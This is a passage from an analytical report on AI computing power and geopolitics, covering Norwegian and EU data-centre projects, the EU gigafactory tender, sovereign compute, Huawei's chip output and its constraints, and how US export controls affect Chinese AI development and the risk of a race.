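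A 230-megawatt site running at full load all year would use about 2 billion kilowatt-hours. Paying 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 10 would save roughly $130 million a year. That saving is useful, but leaving the site's servers idle for six weeks would waste just as much, by the method used earlier for Texas.

The cold climate also reduces the power needed for cooling. Data centres in hot countries need chillers, in effect very large refrigerators, but in Narvik the outside air is cold enough for most of the year to carry away the heat with little more than fans and pumps. If this lowered a site's power usage effectiveness from 1.4 to 1.2, it would save 20 megawatts for every 100 megawatts of IT power.

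Norway doesn't have much more of this power to offer, though, because its national surplus is only about a gigawatt. Nscale also wants to build a data centre of up to a gigawatt at Hemnes, farther south, but the grid queue is so full that other projects would have to drop out first (Valle, 2026, *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*). Hemnes and a fully expanded Narvik would together need about one and a half times the surplus.

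Electricity is more expensive in much of the rest of Europe because gas-fired power stations often set the price and Europe imports most of its gas. In a wholesale market, every producer receives roughly the price charged by the most expensive plant needed at that moment. Large sites may also have to wait years for grid upgrades, as in the United States.

Grid officials told Nscale not to expect power for its data centre project at Loughton, near London, until the 2030s, according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale data center deal in UK*, and Microsoft gave up its place there. OpenAI had already paused its British project, Stargate UK, in April 2026, blaming energy prices and regulation.

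### The EU's gigafactories

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025. Interested companies and groups told the Commission they expected to buy at least three million GPUs in total, according to a trade report republished by BeBeez. The Commission planned to invite bids in late 2025 but didn't do so until 30 July 2026. By then it had cut the planned public funding from €20 billion to €10 billion, according to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*.

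The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, is running the competition. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) provides for four medium sites and three large ones, each built in two phases.

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips, phase 1 (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, phase 2 (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
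| Minimum IT power, phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| National money | At least as much as the EU's | At least as much as the EU's |

If all seven sites met the phase 1 minimum, they would together have 220,000 H100-equivalents, about 15 percent of Colossus 2. At the phase 2 minimum they would have 600,000, or about 40 percent. A consortium may build a bigger site but gets no extra EU money for it. If it did no other work, one large site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could still match Grok 4's training run in about 73 days, using eight-bit numbers at 40 percent of peak speed.

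The EU and the participating countries will buy computing time over five years for researchers, small companies and public authorities, and payments start only once a site is ready. The consortium has to finance the buildings, chips and running costs, and sells the rest of the capacity to other customers.

The EU's contribution is also limited to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. A large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment alone to receive the full €1 billion. EuroHPC JU estimates that a whole gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so a project near that minimum would receive less than the full amount.

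Only €1 billion of the EU's planned €5 billion is available now. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments haven't yet agreed. The Commission's headline figure of €30 billion also depends on private investors contributing at least €20 billion.

Bidders for the EU's AI gigafactories have been slow to commit. Three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November, nobody had submitted a bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The deadline moved to 3 December, and EuroHPC JU then gave bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures. At the end of November, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reported that the deadline for large sites had moved again, to 30 December.

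The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027. The winners will have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to start operating, so some of the first sites may not open until the second half of 2028. By then Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should have about 15 times the power that a large gigafactory must reach in its second phase.

Some potential bidders doubt there will be enough customers. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* cites industry experts who say that very few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. They also object to a rule that they say splits computing equally between training and running models, when demand is closer to 30 percent for training and 70 percent for running.

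The second complaint seems overstated. For medium sites, the tender's equal split between development platforms and ready-made AI services applies only to the computing time that public authorities buy. A consortium can sell the rest however it likes. The concern about demand is more serious, because public buyers alone can't keep a gigafactory in business.

The programme may also subsidise some computing power that Europe would have had anyway. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that wants to run a gigafactory near Prague, is already building a data centre there and will open it even if its bid fails. EU support would let the company expand it.

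### What "sovereign compute" can mean

Governments often promise "sovereign compute", but the term can mean several things. A country may want data centres on its own soil, so that its courts and inspectors can reach them. It may also want its own citizens or companies to own them, or want to be independent of American chips and law, which is by far the hardest of these to achieve.

| | Narvik | EU gigafactories |
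|---|---|---|
| On national or EU soil | Yes | Required |
| National or EU ownership | Partly: a British owner whose largest shareholder is Norwegian | Required for the company leading each consortium |
| Independent of US law | No: Microsoft is the main customer | Required for the core facility, but not for services that large customers run there |
| Independent of US chips | No | No: European chips are optional |

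Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, the US authorities can require an American cloud company to hand over data it controls, wherever it stores the data. They could therefore order Microsoft to hand over a Norwegian customer's data stored in Narvik. The customer can encrypt stored data and keep the key, but a model usually has to process the data unencrypted.

The gigafactory rules go much further. European staff must run the critical systems from within the EU, and operating data must stay there, protected from foreign legal demands. The leading company must be under EU control, which is judged by voting rights, board appointments and commercial ties as well as majority ownership.

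But the rules also let large customers, including American cloud companies, run their own services at a gigafactory without meeting the sovereignty conditions, though the operator must still screen everyone who uses the site. Because demand is uncertain, some consortia may need an American cloud company to use their spare capacity, which would reduce the share of the site's computing that is sovereign in the strictest sense.

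No project is close to independence from American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winners get hardware. Bidders must plan to use European software within four years of opening, but the tender only encourages them to consider European chips.

American export rules therefore apply even to a site that Europeans own and run. EU buyers generally don't need a licence to import AI chips, but the November rule on renting would apply to their Chinese customers. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents could rent less than 1 percent of its capacity to Chinese companies without anyone needing a US licence.

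If Washington stopped exporting chips to Europe, Europe could retaliate by withholding ASML's lithography machines, which TSMC needs. That makes a complete break unlikely, though it gives a European data centre little protection in a smaller dispute.

### The case for building among allies

Allied democracies can give American developers more power than is available at home, with less danger than the Gulf. Their courts are more independent of the government, and many of their intelligence services already work with American ones against spies and hackers. This should reduce the risks of theft, interference and pressure from the host government. The Biden administration used similar reasoning in its AI Diffusion Rule, which let Norway, Japan and 16 other allies and partners import unlimited chips.

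Attacking an ally is also more likely to start a larger war. Narvik is roughly 450 kilometres from Russia, well within missile range, but NATO members have promised to defend one another. The UAE had no comparable guarantee when Iran struck. Nobody knows how NATO would respond to sabotage of a data centre or an undersea cable, especially if it couldn't prove who was responsible.

Expensive electricity adds relatively little to the total cost of a data centre. At the European average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt data centre running all year would cost about $570 million more to power than at Narvik's prices. That is about 11 percent of the annual cost of its servers and networking, assuming they last five years. A site with expensive electricity could still be worthwhile if it opened much sooner.

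Many European sites would open later than American ones, because few countries get power to data centres as quickly as the United States. Norway may be faster than England, but even the Narvik site will open months later than originally planned.

Scale is a problem too. Norway's entire power surplus is smaller than Colossus 2's current IT power, and the EU plans to spread its support over seven much smaller sites. Together, allied countries could add a lot of capacity for inference and medium-sized training runs, but there is little sign that any of these projects will soon host the largest runs.

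Brookings warns that even close allies' rules on data and intelligence may not suit the United States. For example, the gigafactory rules protect European data from American courts. Those protections could also make it harder for US officials to check a training run in Europe, which is part of what European governments want.

Japan and South Korea have stronger chip industries than most of Europe, but they import most of their fuel, so a blockade or a war in the Gulf could threaten their power supplies. Japan also has frequent earthquakes, and its eastern and western grids run at different frequencies, which limits how much power they can share. South Korea's main difficulty is getting enough power to the crowded area around Seoul, which is also within reach of North Korean weapons.

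### The Pax Silica Declaration

The United States doesn't limit its technology partnerships to democracies. Its State Department leads Pax Silica, an initiative on AI and supply chain security. The prologue to the Pax Silica declaration compares computing power and minerals in this century to oil and steel in the last. CSIS counted ten signatories in early 2026, including Qatar and the UAE, monarchies whose national governments aren't democratic.

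Supporters can reasonably answer that a supply chain needs energy, minerals and money as well as shared values. But that makes membership poor evidence that a country is a safe place for a frontier model, since a government can be a reliable supplier and still spy on its critics.

Signing doesn't guarantee easy access to chips either, since Qatar didn't get the licence exemption that the UAE received in July 2026.

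## China's own chips and data centres

Chinese developers can't easily buy or rent the best American chips, so they increasingly depend on chips made by Chinese companies. The largest Chinese designer of AI chips is Huawei, a telecoms and electronics company that sells them under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 production will equal the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. That is enough for a few very large training runs, but far too little to match American developers' total computing power.

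### How many chips Huawei makes

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Later estimates are about four times higher. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports that IDC, a market research firm, put Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000. Epoch AI estimates 800,000.

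Foreign parts probably explain much of the difference. Kessler was forecasting production capacity and may not have counted Huawei's stocks of these parts. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimated that the stocks included more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, which Huawei had obtained despite export controls. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, contains two dies, so the stock could supply about 1.4 million chips.

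KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* reported that Huawei was targeting 600,000 910Cs for the year, citing people familiar with the matter. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types in 2026. Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* says IDC counted 572,000 in the first half of the year. Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 more in the second half to reach Epoch AI's figure.

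Most of the 2026 chips belong to the new Ascend 950 series, which does about 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, half as many as an H100. The 910C doesn't natively support FP8, the eight-bit format used to rate the H100, so Epoch AI compares the two chips' sixteen-bit speeds instead, which makes a 910C worth about 0.8 of an H100. Epoch AI expects 1.07 million of the 950s and 430,000 of the 910Cs:

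(1.07 million × 0.5) + (430,000 × 0.8) ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents

The table converts the other figures by treating every chip as a 910C. This overstates the 2025 totals somewhat, because some of those chips were an older, weaker model.

| Estimate | Year | Ascend chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | Up to 200,000 | Up to 160,000 |
| IDC | 2025 | 812,000 | Up to 650,000 |
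| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Up to 640,000 |
| Reported target, 910C only | 2026 | 600,000 | 480,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, add only a little to Huawei's output. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of the computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The Colossus 2 data centre alone has more computing power than that. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 23 million H100s.

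Training a model with as much computation as Grok 4 would take about 73,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed, or 8 percent of Huawei's 2026 output. But the training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need 16 million H100-equivalents for six months, which is 18 years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate.

### What limits production

Huawei's main foundry is SMIC, the largest in China. Export controls keep SMIC from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it uses older machines that print with deep ultraviolet light. The wavelength of this light is too long to print the finest patterns in one pass, so SMIC splits each of these patterns into several simpler ones and prints them one after another, which takes longer and allows more errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre,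 about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin GPUs.

Errors are especially costly for large dies, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those dies worked, the share of working dies of any other size on the same process would be:

share that work = 0.7^(area ÷ 137)

Only 18 percent of dies would work at the 910C's die size of 665 square millimetres, compared with 35 percent at 400 square millimetres. The 70 percent is an assumption, but the effect of die size helps explain why Huawei made the 950's dies only about 400 square millimetres. Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware reports that JP Morgan estimates an Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC.

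SMIC still seems able to make enough logic dies. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated its advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that 20,000 wafers a month would yield millions of Ascend dies. But Huawei has to share that capacity with phone chips and with Cambricon, which aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. Before the US ban of December 2024, China stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks. Each 910C needs eight, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. The main Chinese replacement comes from the memory maker CXMT. Tom's Hardware reports in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's newest high-bandwidth memory works, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix.

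Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half probably use a slower kind of memory, which is good enough for processing a user's prompt but less suitable for generating the answer. This is uncertain because Tom's Hardware lists a product based on the same chip as having high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei doesn't say who makes that memory.

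Epoch AI expects that Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. That is around 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. Smuggling ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers could provide would raise Huawei's output to only 11 percent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than Nvidia's total for 2026.

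Forecasts this far ahead could be wrong. SMIC surprised experts in 2022 by reaching a 7-nanometre process without EUV machines, and CXMT made $19.6 billion in profit in the first nine months of 2026, which can help pay for new plants. Huawei plans to stack logic dies to fit in more transistors, but not in its AI chips until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to do the same two years earlier with better dies.

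### Larger clusters, more electricity and cheaper models

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192 chips in 128 racks and has about as much computing power as 4,100 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's GB200s would supply the same amount in 23 racks.

The extra racks need more switches, optical links and power, and they add more parts that can fail. In Nvidia's rack, any of the 72 GPUs can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei can't provide that speed between every pair of chips when there are thousands of them, so distant chips share links and may have to wait for one another. Huawei's software therefore has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, and it is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from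 Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

Huawei's hardware also costs more for the same peak computing power. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the better version of the 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much peak computing power per dollar. The two chips provide about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so Huawei is more competitive in work that depends mainly on memory, such as generating text.

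China has plenty of electricity to run inefficient chips, since it generates more than twice as much as the United States. If Huawei's chips needed three times as much power for the same computing as those at the largest American sites, a year's production of them would draw about 2.2 gigawatts, well under 1 percent of China's average generation. That is 1.5 gigawatts more than chips as efficient as the American ones would draw, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the difference would cost $1.3 billion a year. The chips would cost about $6 billion a year if they were $20,000 each and lasted five years. China can afford the extra electricity, but having plenty of it doesn't make up for a shortage of chips.

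The Chinese government is also trying to make better use of existing data centres. Its National Unified Computing Power Network, launched in 2022, pools capacity across the country, and 60 percent of that capacity is planned for designated hubs. A shared network helps customers find spare chips, but it can't easily combine chips in different cities for one training run.

Developers need fewer chips if their models are more efficient. In November the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. Outsiders have not yet tested this claim.

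Developers can also save computation through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. This can spare them much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers, but only if someone else has already built a better model and they can still get its answers. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has denied that distillation explains its progress.

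### Have US controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese companies say they are short of computing power. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would train its models more slowly and update them later, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, thinks his company's shortage may grow over the next two years.

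Smaller developers may suffer more. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or longer if it loses all the computing it rents abroad, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The source said that capacity in China couldn't fill the gap. IFP estimates that foreign data centres provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. The November rental rule and stricter enforcement against smuggling therefore threaten more than 40 percent of the supply.

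Chips do not explain every delay. Z.ai failed to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November as planned, but the rental rule took effect only that month and gives existing providers until February to get licences. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said those safeguards would have the quicker effect because they hinder post-training. He also expects the limits on rented chips to have a major impact on the pre-training of flagship models.

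The next year should provide better evidence. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind the other two after February, losing access to rented chips would be a likely reason. If all four slow down, distillation safeguards or a general shortage would be at least as plausible an explanation.

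#### A gap of months

So far the best Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates that leading open-weight models (those anyone can download, many of them Chinese) are four to seven months behind the frontier, though its estimate covers only cyber tasks. In September, Mozilla estimated a gap of three to six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The same article reports that Epoch AI puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and says the general gap could grow to nine months.

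The small gap doesn't show that computing power is unimportant. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as assumed earlier, waiting six months reduces the computation needed for a given result by a factor of only 1.7. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should then be about two years behind, if it has no other advantage. Chinese developers have done better than that partly by renting and smuggling American chips, and perhaps by distilling American models. The small gap is therefore partly evidence that they got around the controls.

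Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a much bigger disadvantage than a six-month gap between the best Chinese and American models suggests. Comparing the best models leaves out most of what compute is used for. A country with few chips can train one excellent model but still be unable to run it for many customers, or to run enough experiments to find the next improvement. American developers may also have better models that they haven't released.

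The evidence that export controls have reduced China's supply of chips is strong, since Huawei lacks the memory chips and lithography machines that they restrict. Beijing has also contributed to the shortage by limiting imports of the H200. The evidence that the controls have delayed particular models is much weaker and comes largely from unnamed sources, and nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls.

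### Why each country trains its models elsewhere

American developers couldn't equip a frontier data centre in China. They would need a US licence for the chips, and BIS would normally refuse one for anything as powerful as a B300, even if the data centre's owner were American.

Chinese law doesn't clearly prohibit a foreign company from training AI models in China. The 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public in China, so they wouldn't stop a company from training a model there for use abroad. But foreign cloud companies have generally had to work through Chinese partners, who would have some control over the data centre. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission. Chinese officials could therefore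 demand access to a model's weights, while American inspectors would need Beijing's approval to obtain the data centre's records.

American developers worry that a host country in the Gulf might pass their technology to China. The risk is greater in China itself, where the host is the rival, and cheap electricity does little to make up for it.

Beijing has similar reasons to keep important computing at home. A Chinese company that rents GPUs in Malaysia is subject to Malaysian law and American export rules, and Washington showed with the November rule how quickly it can threaten that supply. In data centres in China, Chinese chips are safer from such decisions than imported ones. Eric Xu of Huawei admits that his company's chips are less powerful than imported ones but says their supply is guaranteed, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report. He also admits that Huawei can't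 yet make enough for the Chinese market.

Pan and Chen (2026) report in *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia’s lead shrinks* that the government has pushed its agencies and Chinese companies to adopt domestic chips. Huawei can use their feedback to improve its software, as Nvidia did by working with leading AI developers. But Chinese developers have to accept weaker chips and help make them usable while competing with American companies that already have better ones.

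### The balance of power and the risk of a race

American supporters of the controls see computing power as a lasting advantage. McGuire (2025), in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called controls on chipmaking equipment the most decisive leverage the United States has in its technological competition with China. He argued that advanced chips matter to both AI and military modernisation, and that China can't make them without equipment from America and its allies.

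CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It argued, however, that these totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one developer. It projected that China could match the largest American training runs for a while, but would fall behind once a single run needed millions of chips.

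Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, produce enough chips in a year to equip one leading developer. But matching Colossus 2 would take about a third more than their entire 2026 production, leaving none for Alibaba, Tencent or anyone else. The government could order that one company get all the chips, but it would be betting on that company and denying chips to others that might have better ideas.

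Chinese commentators disagree about how much harm the controls do. *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, argues that they have sped up the country's efforts to build an independent industry. But Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, described the combined effect of the chip rules and distillation safeguards as a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. His widely shared online post on the subject was taken down. Both views could be right, since a shortage can hurt developers for several years while giving domestic chipmakers the customers they need.

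Whether a larger American lead makes AI safer depends on how Washington uses it. A country well ahead has time to delay a dangerous model, whereas one that expects a rival to catch up within months has a reason to release it. But a large lead could also encourage the United States to keep going in the hope of winning outright. CSIS describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will dominate for a century. If leaders in both countries believe this, neither has much reason to stop, and the country with fewer chips has more reason to doubt that a pause would be fair.

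Hindustan Times reports that smaller Chinese developers are unprofitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money. A chip shortage could therefore lead them to use less computing power for safety tests, although there is no public evidence yet that it has.

Secrecy could make a race harder to control. CSIS expects China to conceal large clusters, perhaps at industrial sites that already use a lot of power, such as aluminium smelters, and thinks the United States might not discover major advances until one or two years later. A measured gap of six months would do little to reassure American officials who took that possibility seriously, because it covers only the models that Chinese developers have chosen to release.
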